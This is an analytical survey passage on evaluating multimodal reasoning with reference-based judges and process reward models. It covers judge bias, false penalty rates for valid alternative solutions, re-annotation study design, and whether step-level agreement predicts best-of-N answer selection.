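*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps and human annotators corrected them, which took about 120 hours, or five minutes per question. The judge, Qwen3-32B, divides each rationale into steps and compares them with the reference without seeing the image or video. Huang and colleagues reason that it doesn't need to, because the reference already spells out the necessary steps.

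This works for a misreading that contradicts the reference, but less well for facts that the reference leaves out. For example, the judge can confirm a claim in the model's output that the top strip is 4 units wide only by deducing the width from the other measurements, and it may have no way to check a claim that the figure is blue.

Their results also illustrate that an unmatched step is not necessarily wrong. On image questions, Qwen3-VL-235B had a precision of only 23%, the share of its steps that the judge found correct and relevant to the reference. Yet it scored 94 out of 100 for avoiding hallucinations, which the judge grades using a list of questions. The two numbers use different units, and a judge without the image will miss some hallucinations. Even so, Huang and colleagues attribute the low precision mostly to redundant or irrelevant steps rather than false ones.

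For the human check, experts repeated the judge's work on 300 randomly chosen evaluation instances, and the researchers calculated the same metrics from both sets of verdicts. Answer accuracy differed by less than 1%. For the finer measures, the main text reports only that the differences were small and consistent.

The judge and the experts can have similar averages and still disagree on many individual steps. If each accepts 60 steps out of 100, they could have accepted the same 60 or disagreed on as many as 80. A kappa calculated step by step would show how far they agreed. It would also matter whether the experts looked at the images, because if they worked only from the text, neither they nor the judge could have checked the steps against the images.

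### Scoring the links in a reasoning tree

Wang and Zhang rely less on the reference. They turn each rationale into a tree, with the pictures and written clues at the bottom and each conclusion above the evidence it uses. They compare only the picture-based conclusions with a reference and have GPT-4 check the logic of the rest, so a model can combine the evidence in its own way without losing marks.

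If a step scores below 0.5, GPT-4 scores it again with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as premises, in case the evaluated model only cited the wrong ones. The step keeps the higher of its original score and 0.8 times the new one. The overall score is a weighted average, where a step at height h in the tree has weight 0.9^|h - 1|. Conclusions drawn directly from the evidence have height 1 and get the most weight.

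These weights fall too slowly with height for the score to rule out the solution with the misread rectangle. Its three steps have heights of 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The misreading might score 0, but the next two steps follow logically from it and could each score 1. The weighted average would then be (0 + 0.9 + 0.81) / 2.71 = 0.63. This is above Wang and Zhang's cut-off of 0.5, so the right answer would still count.

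They chose GPT-4 by scoring 200 randomly selected reasoning instances by hand and comparing five models' scores with the human scores. GPT-4 had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four models' errors ranged from 0.143 for Qwen2-72B to 0.231 for Llama-3-8B. This check is closer to a test of correctness than STEPSTEM's, because people scored the reasoning itself, not its overlap with a reference.

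Whether an error of 0.095 is small depends on how the human scores were spread. If people had given a score of 1 to 90% of the instances and 0 to the rest, a scorer that always answered 1 would have an error of 0.10, almost as low as GPT-4's. Wang and Zhang do not give the spread in the main text, nor do they report how closely two people agreed. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4 was the best of the five candidates, but weaker evidence that it was accurate enough.

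### Judges that overrate similarity

A judge can also misjudge how well a solution matches the reference. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on visual puzzles taken mainly from China's civil service examination. Three language models rated, out of 10, how well OpenAI o1's solutions to 40 of the 600 puzzles aligned with reasoning paths written by people. Human evaluators found only 6 of the 40 answers correct, yet the average similarity ratings ranged from 6.35 to 8.35, depending on the judge and the version of the reference.

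Bi and colleagues conclude that the judges overestimate the quality of reasoning. The comparison is not quite direct, because people marked the final answers and the judges rated the reasoning paths. A solution can follow the right path almost to the end and still arrive at the wrong option, and a high similarity rating would then be fair.

In a more telling test, they had the judges compare the human path with an expanded version of itself, which should get close to full marks.

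| Judge | o1's path and the expanded reference | Human path and the expanded reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.80 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 8.10 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.35 | 9.85 |

The judges scored o1's reasoning only 0.55 to 1.5 points below what was essentially a wordier version of the reference, even though o1's reasoning usually led to a wrong answer. With such a narrow range, a judge would struggle to tell a sound solution from a fluent but faulty one.

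Bi and colleagues also report that the judges gave higher ratings when a solution included its final choice, even though most of those choices were wrong. This was largely true of the two DeepSeek models. With the original human path as the reference, for example, including the choice raised the larger model's average rating of o1 from 6.60 to 7.65. But Llama 3.3 gave slightly lower ratings in every comparison, so the bias seems specific to particular judges.

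The table shows what each of the five papers reports about human checks.

| | What people judged | How many | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | no human check of the judge | none | none |
| *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* | how much of the reference a solution covered | 80 solutions, three experts each | plots, no coefficient |
| Huang and colleagues | the same tasks as the judge | 300 evaluation instances | answer accuracy within 1%, no step-level figure in the main text |
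| Wang and Zhang | the quality of the reasoning, from 0 to 1 | 200 reasoning instances | mean absolute error of 0.095 |
| Bi and colleagues | whether the final answer was right | 40 answers | none for path similarity |

### When a tested model drafts the references

A model may score higher against references that it drafted itself. In *MM-THEBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of every reference and had the highest recall of the fourteen models on image questions, at 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, came second with 63%. Qwen3-VL-235B answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model but had a recall of 58%.

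Huang and colleagues recognise the conflict and use Gemini 2.5 Pro's results mainly to validate the annotations, not as evidence that the model reasons better. The same caution should probably apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models may really cover the necessary steps more fully, but the references may also reflect how Gemini tends to choose a route and divide it into steps. In MME-CoT, GPT-4o drafted the references and graded the solutions, and it also had the highest recall, though by less than a point over QVQ-72B.

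Researchers could test for this kind of bias by having people write new references for a sample of questions, without seeing a model's draft, and then checking whether the Gemini models still lead. Asking people to check the matches would not expose the bias, because Gemini's steps really would match the references.

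## How to count valid solutions that were wrongly marked down

A reference-based scorer can mark down a valid solution because the reference doesn't include its approach. To measure how often this happens, people have to judge solutions without seeing the reference, and they need a clear definition of what they are counting.

### What counts as a valid alternative chain

A rationale is a valid alternative chain if it meets three conditions:

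1. Every statement that its answer depends on is true of the picture and the question.
2. Each conclusion, up to and including the right final answer, follows from what comes before it.
3. The answer depends on at least one intermediate result that no reference chain contains, and that result is more than a finer breakdown of a reference step.

The table applies this to the area problem, with subtraction as the only reference.

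| Kind of chain | Example | Valid? | New route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alternative | "The bottom strip is 6 × 2 = 12 and the top strip is 4 × 2 = 8, so the area is 20." | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase | "The full rectangle would cover 24 square units. The notch removes 4, which leaves 20." | yes | no |
| Skipped step | "The area is 24 - 4 = 20." | yes | no |
| Lucky wrong chain | "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle, so the area is 20." | no | irrelevant |
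| Self-correcting chain | "The area is 6 × 4 = 24. But a corner is missing, so it is 24 - 4 = 20." | yes, if the answer no longer depends on the error | no |

Annotators need a written limit on how much reasoning a solution can skip, because a step like "The area is 20" gives them nothing to judge. For self-correction, *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on a mistake, and correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. AudioProcessBench uses a very similar rule.

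The false penalty rate is the share of valid rationales that a scorer grades below a stated threshold. It covers paraphrases, skipped steps and new routes, so researchers interested in new routes need to calculate the rate for those separately.

### A re-annotation study, step by step

1. **Build the pool.** Researchers choose the threshold in advance, run the scorer on rationales from several models, and keep those with right answers.
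2. **Sample across the whole range of scores.** They can take extra chains from the low end, as long as they record how much of the pool each score band makes up and weight the results accordingly. Yan and colleagues drew five trajectories for every combination of four models, three task groups and four diagnostic categories. This covers rare cases well.
3. **Hide the score, the reference and the model's name.** Annotators see the picture, the question and the rationale, and solve the problem themselves first. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, a text-only benchmark of engineering problems, asked experts to solve an instance of each problem type by hand before they saw the reference solution.
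4. **Have two people judge validity independently.** Each marks the chain valid, invalid or undecidable, and points to the first fault. A few chains with planted faults show whether the annotators are paying attention. When Gull and colleagues hid defective problem types among the real ones, their experts rejected them in all 60 readings.
5. **Resolve disputes.** A third person decides the cases on which the two differ. The researchers still report kappa for the original verdicts, because agreement after discussion says little about how hard the task was.
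6. **Record the route.** To avoid anchoring, the annotators see the reference only now, when they sort each valid chain into one of the kinds in the table.

### Why auditing only low scores misleads

Auditing only the chains that the scorer marked down would require fewer annotations. Suppose 1,000 chains have right answers. The scorer gives 200 of them a low score, and annotators find that 60 of those are valid. Of the other 800, 90% are valid.

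| | Scored low | Scored high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Not valid | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

These counts answer several different questions:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the scorer marks down a right-answer chain, how likely is it that the chain was valid? | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| How often does the scorer mark down a valid chain? (false penalty rate) | 60 / 780 | 7.7% |
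| How often does a flawed chain with a right answer get a high score? | 80 / 220 | 36% |

An audit of low-scored chains gives only the share of those chains that are sound, which is 30%. A reader could easily take this to mean that the scorer rejects 30% of sound chains, almost four times the real rate.

The 30% also depends heavily on the model that wrote the chains. Suppose the same scorer grades chains from a better model, and 950 of the 1,000 right-answer chains are valid. If it marks down valid and flawed chains at the same rates as before, it will give low scores to about 73 valid chains and 32 flawed ones. The share of low-scored chains that are valid then rises from 30% to 70%.

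The overall false penalty rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of solution. Suppose 100 of the 780 valid chains take an alternative route, and the scorer marks down 45 of these but only 15 of the other 680. The false penalty rate is then 45% for alternative routes and about 2% for the rest. A benchmark using this scorer would be very unfair to a model that doesn't solve problems in the usual way, though quite fair to one that does.

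Most of the annotators' time should still go to low-scored chains, because they add more uncertainty to the false penalty rate. In a large pool with the same proportions, if 30 of 100 sampled low-scored chains are valid, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which by itself would put the false penalty rate between 5.5% and 9.8%. If 90 of 100 sampled high-scored chains are valid, the range is only 7.3% to 8.2%. But the high-scored sample is still needed to estimate how many valid chains there are in total and how many flawed ones the scorer accepted.

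### What researchers have counted so far

No study seems to have published a false penalty rate for multimodal rationales, or even a count of valid alternative chains that a scorer marked down. The closest evidence comes from the references in STEPSTEM and from audits of text-only chains and short answers.

In STEPSTEM, 72 of the 283 problems (25%) have a second verified solution and 14 have a third. According to *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, experts looked for other strategies themselves and asked models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest some. They kept a solution only if it was correct, consistent and substantially different from the existing ones.

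These counts show that on at least a quarter of the problems (72 of 283), a scorer with only one reference could mark down a valid solution that takes another known route. They don't show how often it would do so, which depends on how many models take that route and how harshly the scorer treats unmatched steps. If 20% of valid solutions to the 72 problems took an uncovered route and the scorer marked down half of those, the false penalty rate from this cause would be about 2.5% across all 283 problems. If 60% took one and the scorer marked down 90% of those, the rate would be about 14%.

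The counts probably miss many valid solutions as well. Experts found a second solution for 34 of 111 engineering problems and 30 of 94 physics problems, but for only 1 of 30 mathematics problems. Many mathematics problems can be solved in more than one way, so the low figure may reflect how the problems were chosen or how hard people searched. The extra reference solutions may also favour the tested models that helped suggest them, as Gemini's drafts may have favoured Gemini in MM-THEBench.

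STEPSTEM could support a partial test of the error rate. Annotators would identify the valid solutions to the 72 problems, and researchers would then remove the reference closest to each valid solution and count how many solutions fell below the threshold. The published analysis compares each trajectory's scores against its best and worst references and finds that they can differ substantially, but it doesn't first check which trajectories are valid.

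The closest count of valid solutions marked wrong comes from a text-only task. In *ConRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) asked systems to use a large collection of documents to find how two named things were connected. The scoring accepted only one chain of intermediate names per question. For example, the reference connected Mickey Mouse to Walt Disney through Minnie Mouse, so a chain through Ub Iwerks, who drew the original sketches of Mickey, got no credit.

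They then examined chains that shared no link with the reference. On the MuSiQue dataset, their own system produced 127 candidate alternative routes across 1,000 questions. They removed 47 that used another name for the same intermediate, skipped it or restated an endpoint. A blind check against the retrieved documents found that 70 of the remaining 80 were valid. On a second dataset, 58 of 61 were valid. In describing the audit, they give no agreement figure and do not say who made the judgements.

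Those shares correspond to the 30% in the example, not the 7.7%. They ranged from 49% to 95% across five systems and two datasets under the same scoring rule, a real case of the figure depending on whose chains are graded. The results for their own system on MuSiQue allow a rough estimate of the false penalty rate, because another 380 chains there matched at least one reference link. If all of those were valid, 70 of 450 valid chains (16%) got no credit because of their route, excluding chains that differed only in wording or skipped a step. The rate would be higher if some of the 380 were invalid. It may not carry over to geometry problems, because two famous names can be connected in many ways.

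A much larger audit is multimodal but covers only final answers. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 37,033 answers that the benchmarks' own scorers had marked wrong on questions about images. One was "Air France", rejected because the reference spelled it "Airfrance". A text-only model judge accepted 31.5% of the rejected answers, and a second judge accepted 33.7%. The first judge agreed closely with people on a sample of 570 (kappa 0.92).

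On the benchmark ST-VQA, 28% to 48% of a model's rejected answers were acceptable but had been marked wrong for their wording. Accepting them raised the models' scores by only 7.5 to 10.8 percentage points, because most answers had already passed. The same errors can therefore look much larger as a share of rejected answers than as a share of all answers. These figures don't measure how often valid solutions are marked down for taking a different route.

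### What the remedies fix and what they cost

**Matching results instead of wording** prevents most penalties for paraphrase. EngTrace counts a reference value as reached if the response states it within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. This matching had an F1 of 0.93 against experts' labels on 300 responses, and 0.96 when a model judge checked the values it had missed. These figures may be slightly too high, because EngTrace used the same study to help set up the checks.

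Matching results against a reference does not help a valid solution that reaches different results. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) use this method on multimodal problems, with one reference per problem, and acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may get incomplete credit. Gull and colleagues acknowledge this too. The scorer can also match numbers that agree by accident. In EngTrace, chance alone could account for matches to up to 17.5% of reference values.

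**Adding references** covers more routes, but each one takes expert time and gives flawed chains another reference they might match. The table shows how many results match for the strip solution and two new ones. The first new solution cuts the figure vertically into a 4 by 4 block and a 2 by 2 block. The second calculates the bottom strip correctly, misreads the missing corner as 4 by 2, and adds the two areas.

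| Solution | Sound? | Subtraction reference only | With strip reference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strips: 12, 8, 20 | yes | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Two blocks side by side: 16, 4, 20 | yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Bottom strip plus missing corner: 12, 8, 20 | no | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The strip solution and the flawed one both get full marks when scored against the second reference. The side-by-side solution gets two out of three with either reference, but one of its matches with the subtraction reference is coincidental, because the solution's 4 is the area of a block and the reference's 4 is the area of the missing corner.

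A scorer that also checks what each number refers to would avoid these mistakes. But if the scorer keeps the best match, each added reference still gives a flawed chain another chance to pass. If a flawed chain has a 5% chance of passing against each reference and the chances are independent, it has a 14% chance of passing against at least one of three. Jiang and colleagues' instruction to list every method helps, but nobody can verify that a list is complete.

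**Accepting correct steps that don't match the reference** is the only one of these remedies that can credit a valid solution nobody anticipated. MME-CoT does this when it calculates precision. However, a person or model then has to recognise a correct step without the reference, and models don't do this reliably.

In EngTrace, the judge can rule that a reference value missing from a response was not needed for the route taken. Gull and colleagues give no credit for this ruling, because the judge also applied it to values that the response had simply failed to state. Still, the rulings seem informative. Result matching alone separated Claude Sonnet 5 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers set aside the values that the judge considered unnecessary. The two models apparently differed in how closely they followed the reference route.

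Judges also miss many errors in solutions with right answers. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in such solutions, and none of four model judges caught more than about a third. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested PRMs on text-only solutions with right answers and flawed steps, and most of the open ones detected fewer than half. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this kind of leniency partly to training data with more correct steps than incorrect ones.

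Suppose a judge re-examines the 200 low-scored chains from the earlier example of 1,000, and accepts 90% of the valid ones and half of the flawed ones.

| | Before the second look | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid chains marked down | 60 of 780 (7.7%) | 6 of 780 (0.8%) |
| Flawed chains accepted | 80 of 220 (36%) | 150 of 220 (68%) |

The judge accepts 54 valid chains that had been marked down, but it also accepts 70 more flawed ones. This may be worthwhile for comparing models that reason in different ways, but not for finding right answers that came from misreadings. Loosening a scorer nearly always lowers the false penalty rate, so researchers who do so should publish the false acceptance rate alongside it.

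### Whether reference-free scorers also mark down unusual routes

Training may still bias a reference-free scorer toward some solution methods. No study seems to have grouped valid solutions by method and compared how such scorers grade them. The existing evidence comes only from text problems, where some of these scorers reject a lot of sound reasoning.

Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some contained no errors, and others contained a mistake that the model later corrected.

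| PRM | Error-free solutions rejected | Self-correcting solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2% | 12% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 7% | 41% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 21% | 73% |

The first column is a false penalty rate, though for older text-only PRMs. The second is one only if a self-corrected solution counts as valid. Yang and colleagues argue that PRMs struggle with self-corrected solutions because conventional training data leaves out everything after the first mistake. If so, PRMs can mark down a kind of reasoning just because it was missing from their training data, and they could do the same to an unusual route.

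False penalties can also vary widely between test sets. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 22.7% of correct steps, but it had accepted 93% of the error-free solutions in the other test. These figures are not directly comparable because the first counts steps and the second counts whole solutions. Still, a PRM that looks safe on one kind of problem may be too strict on another. In *Socratic-PRMBench*, PRMs also judged some patterns of reasoning better than others. This is consistent with a bias against unfamiliar routes, but errors may just be harder to spot in some patterns.

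Prompted judges also flag correct steps as errors. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a manual check of 90 text-only solutions that had the right answer but in which a small reasoning model had flagged an error. About 23% of the flagged steps were not errors. Because the check covered only flagged solutions, this figure again corresponds to the 30% in the example and is not a false penalty rate.

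Some bias can be expected from training labels based on continuations, because they can reject correct steps on a route that the model has trouble completing. Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, and the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, so at least some labels depended on which model continued the solution. A PRM trained on them could learn to give low scores to routes that one particular model has trouble completing.

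A re-annotation study could test this directly. After annotators record the route of each valid chain, researchers can run any reference-free scorer on those chains and compare its false penalty rates for common and rare routes. They should preferably compare routes within the same problem so that difficulty does not distort the results.

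## Whether agreement predicts better answer selection

The usual second test of a scorer is best-of-N selection. Researchers count how many of the answers the scorer picks are right, which requires an answer key but no human labels.

Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench partly because testing scorers by the answers they choose has two drawbacks. Most of the computation goes into generating the candidate answers, not scoring them. The results also depend on the model that generated the answers, so researchers can't compare scorers that chose among different models' answers. A benchmark of human step labels avoids both problems, but it is a good substitute only if scorers that agree more with those labels also choose better answers.

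### From step scores to one choice

Choosing an answer with a PRM requires combining its step scores into one score per candidate. Wang and colleagues average them, and *InternVL3* (2025), which describes a later family of models, uses their PRM the same way. *SCAN* (2025), a study of PRMs for text-only mathematics, takes the lowest step score instead, so one low-scoring step gives the whole answer a low score.

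Suppose a policy writes three answers to the area problem. The first uses the two strips. The second gives the formula for the area of a rectangle, overlooks the missing corner and calculates 6 × 4 = 24. The third makes the same mistake but adds six routine steps. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Step scores | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strips (answer 20) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
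| Missing corner overlooked (answer 24) | 0.99, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Same mistake, padded (answer 24) | the same three, plus six of 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this PRM rejects only the false claim that the rectangle is complete. If people judge each step on its own, the PRM's labels match theirs on all fifteen steps. Yet ranking solutions by their average step score selects the padded wrong answer, and ranking them by their highest step score also leads to 24. Only ranking by the lowest step score selects the strip solution.

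A scorer can also disagree with human labels without selecting worse answers. For example, accepting the 5 by 4 misreading lowers a scorer's agreement but not its accuracy. Automatic labels based on whether a step can still lead to the right answer may therefore suit selection better than human labels.

Step-level F1 also needs a cut-off, which answer selection does not use. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) tries a range of cut-offs for each PRM and keeps the one with the highest F1. Any two scores above the cut-off then count as the same verdict, even if the difference between them would decide which answer is selected.

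### VisualPRM choosing among eight answers

Wang and colleagues tested several scorers on sets of eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B. Without selection, the model averaged 32.8 over seven benchmarks, and choosing one of the eight answers at random gave 33.0. The last three columns show the accuracy with each way of combining step scores.

| Scorer | Step macro F1 | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
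| InternVL2.5-8B as judge | 48.0 | 33.2 | | |
| InternVL2.5-78B as judge | 52.6 | 34.2 | | |
| PRM trained on whether a step raises the chance of success | 55.0 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| PRM trained only up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 37.0 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 35.9 |

With averaging, the five scorers rank in the same order on both tests, with a correlation of 0.98. The two judges hardly improved answer selection because they gave similar scores to most solutions.

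This is good evidence that a scorer near chance at judging steps is also of little use for choosing answers, at least with this policy. But there are only five scorers, and three of them are versions of one PRM. Anything that improved the training could have improved both step judgement and answer selection, without the first causing the second.

Answer selection also depends heavily on how the step scores are combined. Using the highest step score instead of the average lowers VisualPRM's result by 5.2 points, although its step verdicts and F1 stay the same. This drop is larger than the 3.7-point gap between VisualPRM and the PRM with an F1 of 55.0. With the highest score, VisualPRM does a point worse than that PRM.

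Wang and colleagues explain that most solutions contain an early step with a score close to 1, so the highest score is a poor guide to the other steps. That is a good reason not to use it, and the more realistic choice between the average and the lowest score changes the result by only 0.7 points. The comparison still shows that step-level F1 alone cannot determine how well a scorer selects answers.

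The paper also reports results for versions of VisualPRM trained with stricter rules for labelling a step correct. F1 ranged from 60.2 to 62.0 and selection accuracy from 40.0 to 41.1. The best and worst versions were the same on both tests, but the middle two swapped ranks. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so these small differences could be noise.

### Why the candidates matter

The same PRM can be much more useful to one policy than to another. VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-26B's average accuracy by 8.9 points, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by only 3.7. Sampling settings matter too. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, which makes a model's answers more varied, the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B with VisualPRM fell from 41.1 to 38.6.

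Much of the improvement doesn't require a scorer. Self-consistency, which chooses the most common final answer, reached 38.8 with eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, 6.0 points more than a single answer. Choosing with VisualPRM instead reached 41.2 in this version of the test, 2.4 points more than self-consistency. A scorer trained on nearly the same data to grade whole solutions reached 39.7, so the step labels probably added about 1.5 points.

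*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at when a scorer beats a vote. Its scorers grade whole responses and captions, not steps, so the study is only indirect evidence about PRMs. Each scorer is a small linear layer on top of a frozen multimodal model. It learns to rate a real caption above a copy with some details changed, such as a red fence described as blue.

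Two scorers were trained on different sets of these edits, divided by how much each edit changed the match between caption and image, as measured by another model, CLIP. The scorers had almost the same accuracy on part of Multimodal RewardBench (.597 and .603). On VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0 on detecting hallucinations and 63.4 on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4 and 56.8.

In best-of-N selection, the scorer trained on the edits that CLIP detected did 3.8 points better than a scorer built on a larger model at choosing captions with fewer invented objects, but 2.9 points worse at choosing answers to questions. The experiment therefore shows that scorers with similar benchmark scores can have different strengths. The main text does not compare this scorer's selection results with those of the other scorer in the pair, so the experiment does not show how much the two differ in selection.

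Better evidence comes from a test by Li and colleagues on 500 hard questions about photographs, with sixteen candidate answers per question. They used policies with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Method of choosing | Answers from the 2B policy | Answers from the 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
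| Scorer built on a 2B model | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Scorer built on an 8B model | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Likelihood under a 2B model, no extra training | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Perfect choice | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B scorer was more accurate than the 2B scorer on the part of Multimodal RewardBench that Li and colleagues use for comparison (.658 to .602). It also chose better among the 2B policy's answers, but it did 3.6 points worse than the 2B scorer on the 8B policy's answers. Choosing by likelihood worked nearly as well as the 2B scorer on the 8B policy's answers, with no statistically significant difference. Yet likelihood was ten points less accurate than the 2B scorer on VL-RewardBench.

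Li and colleagues attribute these results to the pool of candidates. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer. On average, 85% of its candidates for a question gave the same answer, and the majority was wrong on about a third of the questions. Suppose thirteen of sixteen answers to the area problem are 24 and three are 20, which is correct. A vote selects 24, but a scorer can select 20 by ranking one of those three first.

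On two established benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU, agreement among the candidates was a better sign of a right answer than the scorer's scores, and voting beat the scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A scorer's benchmark accuracy does not measure how a particular policy's mistakes are distributed. On the hard questions, the 2B scorer achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice when choosing among the 2B policy's answers, and more than half when choosing among the 8B policy's.

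Li and colleagues then trained a scorer on answers and captions generated by the policies and labeled by automatic checks. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was .615, lower than the two earlier scorers' .669 and .682. Yet the captions it chose contained invented objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the policies' default captions, while the earlier scorers brought no such improvement. Part of this improvement may be specific to the measure, because the same check for invented objects supplied training labels and graded the results. They also ran each selection test with only one random seed.

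The point about candidates should apply to PRMs too, since a PRM can only choose among the answers the policy generates. The finding that benchmark accuracy does not predict selection is less certain to apply, because step-level F1 measures something different from a preference between two responses and could be a better or worse predictor.

### Prompted models as step scorers

Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked in *VILBENCH* whether models that answer questions well are also good scorers. Seven models graded each step from 1 to 5 and chose among up to sixteen answers from GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues did not compare the grades with human step labels, so their study does not measure agreement.

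Among seven models tested on two benchmarks, a model's own accuracy had almost no correlation with its usefulness as a step scorer. The correlation was higher when the models graded whole answers. GPT-4o answered questions best but was a poor scorer, possibly because it overrates responses. With only seven models, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.75, so a substantial relationship could still exist.

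The MathVerse results are more informative because Tu and colleagues separated questions that depend mostly on text from those that depend mostly on the picture.

| Method | Mostly text | Mostly visual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's default answer | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Choice by whole-answer scores | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Choice by step scores | 62.0 | 48.9 |

The scorers improved results on the text questions but worsened them on the visual ones. Some of the loss may be because randomly sampled answers can be worse on average than the default answer. Still, we would expect this pattern if scorers often miss errors in reading the images. A single F1 score for both kinds of question would hide the difference between them.

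Tu and colleagues also found that averaging the last two step scores worked better than using the last score alone, by 0.4 and 0.6 points on the two benchmarks where they tried it. The difference is small, but it illustrates another mismatch between F1, which weights every step equally, and answer selection, where the steps near the answer may matter more.

Their own benchmark, ViLBench, is less useful for deciding whether to grade steps or whole answers, because they chose its 600 questions from those where step scoring had done better than whole-answer scoring. On these questions, step scoring's advantage was 3.0 points with candidates from GPT-4o, but only 0 to 0.9 points with candidates from three other policies. At least part of the 3.0-point advantage probably comes from how they chose the questions.

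Adding candidates does not always improve accuracy. On ViLBench, going from eight candidates to sixteen lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points with three prompted models as scorers, and raised it by 0.3 points with two trained PRMs. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but it also gives the scorer more chances to rank a wrong one first.

### How far agreement tracks selection

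Benchmark accuracy can predict selection when scorers differ widely in quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which covers text-only scorers, reports a correlation of 0.87 between a scorer's benchmark result and its performance in best-of-N selection. Li and colleagues themselves cite an earlier correlation above 0.9 for multimodal judges on VL-RewardBench. Both results concern whole responses, but they are good evidence that benchmarks have some value for predicting selection.

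The correlations are compatible with the reversals that Li and colleagues found. If a study includes both very poor and very good scorers, the correlation can be high even when the benchmark cannot rank the good ones. The correlation can also vary by task. In *RewardBench 2*, it was lower for following instructions and recalling facts than for mathematics.

No study seems to have plotted step-level F1 against selection gains across many multimodal PRMs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) plots a similar relationship for tool-using agents and finds that models that judge steps well also tend to judge final outcomes well. But judging outcomes differs from choosing the best of several answers, and some models with similar accuracy on outcomes differed markedly in their accuracy on steps.

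*RelPRM* (2026) introduces a process reward model (PRM) with an F1 of 66.2 on VisualProcessBench, 4.2 points above VisualPRM. When both PRMs chose among the same eight InternVL2.5-8B answers to each question, the new one had an average accuracy of 42.7, 1.5 points above VisualPRM. It did better on six of seven benchmarks and slightly worse on MathVision.

Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, found the opposite pattern. They trained PRMs with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same data. The smaller PRM was 5% better at detecting step errors, but the larger one had higher average selection accuracy with all four policies they tested with both. A PRM may therefore help choose good answers even when it is not especially good at locating errors. The researchers also found that scoring complete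 solutions could work better than using the PRM to choose each next step.

The table collects these comparisons. Positive numbers favour the scorer named first.

| Comparison | Difference in step judging | Difference in selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM and InternVL2.5-8B as judge | +14.0 | +7.9 |
| VisualPRM and the PRM trained on improvement | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| RelPRM and VisualPRM | +4.2 | +1.5 |
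| VisualPRM and versions with stricter labels | +1.0 to +1.8 | +0.6 to +1.1 |
| 3B and 7B PRMs of Ong and colleagues | about +5 | -0.2 to -1.1 |

The evidence that agreement predicts selection is strongest for F1 scores between about 48 and 62, among related scorers that average their step scores and choose among answers from InternVL2.5-8B. In that range, scorers that led by seven or more F1 points were clearly better at selecting answers, but those that led by four or five points were sometimes better and sometimes worse. The table has only one comparison above 62, so it is little help in choosing between PRMs that score 66 and 69.

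Even results for the same policy and number of candidates may not be comparable across papers. Majority voting among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B averaged 38.8 in Wang and colleagues' tests, but works out to 40.5 from the figures in *RelPRM*. This 1.7-point difference is larger than RelPRM's lead over VisualPRM, even though neither vote used a scorer.

Researchers could settle much of this by publishing fixed pools of answers from several policies and having every PRM choose among them. They would generate the answers only once, which avoids most of the computation that Wang and colleagues worried about. The study would need more PRMs than these papers compare, because with only seven scorers, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.11 to 0.95. It should also include recent policies, because a PRM that is good at finding an older model's mistakes may miss the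 ones that a stronger model still makes.

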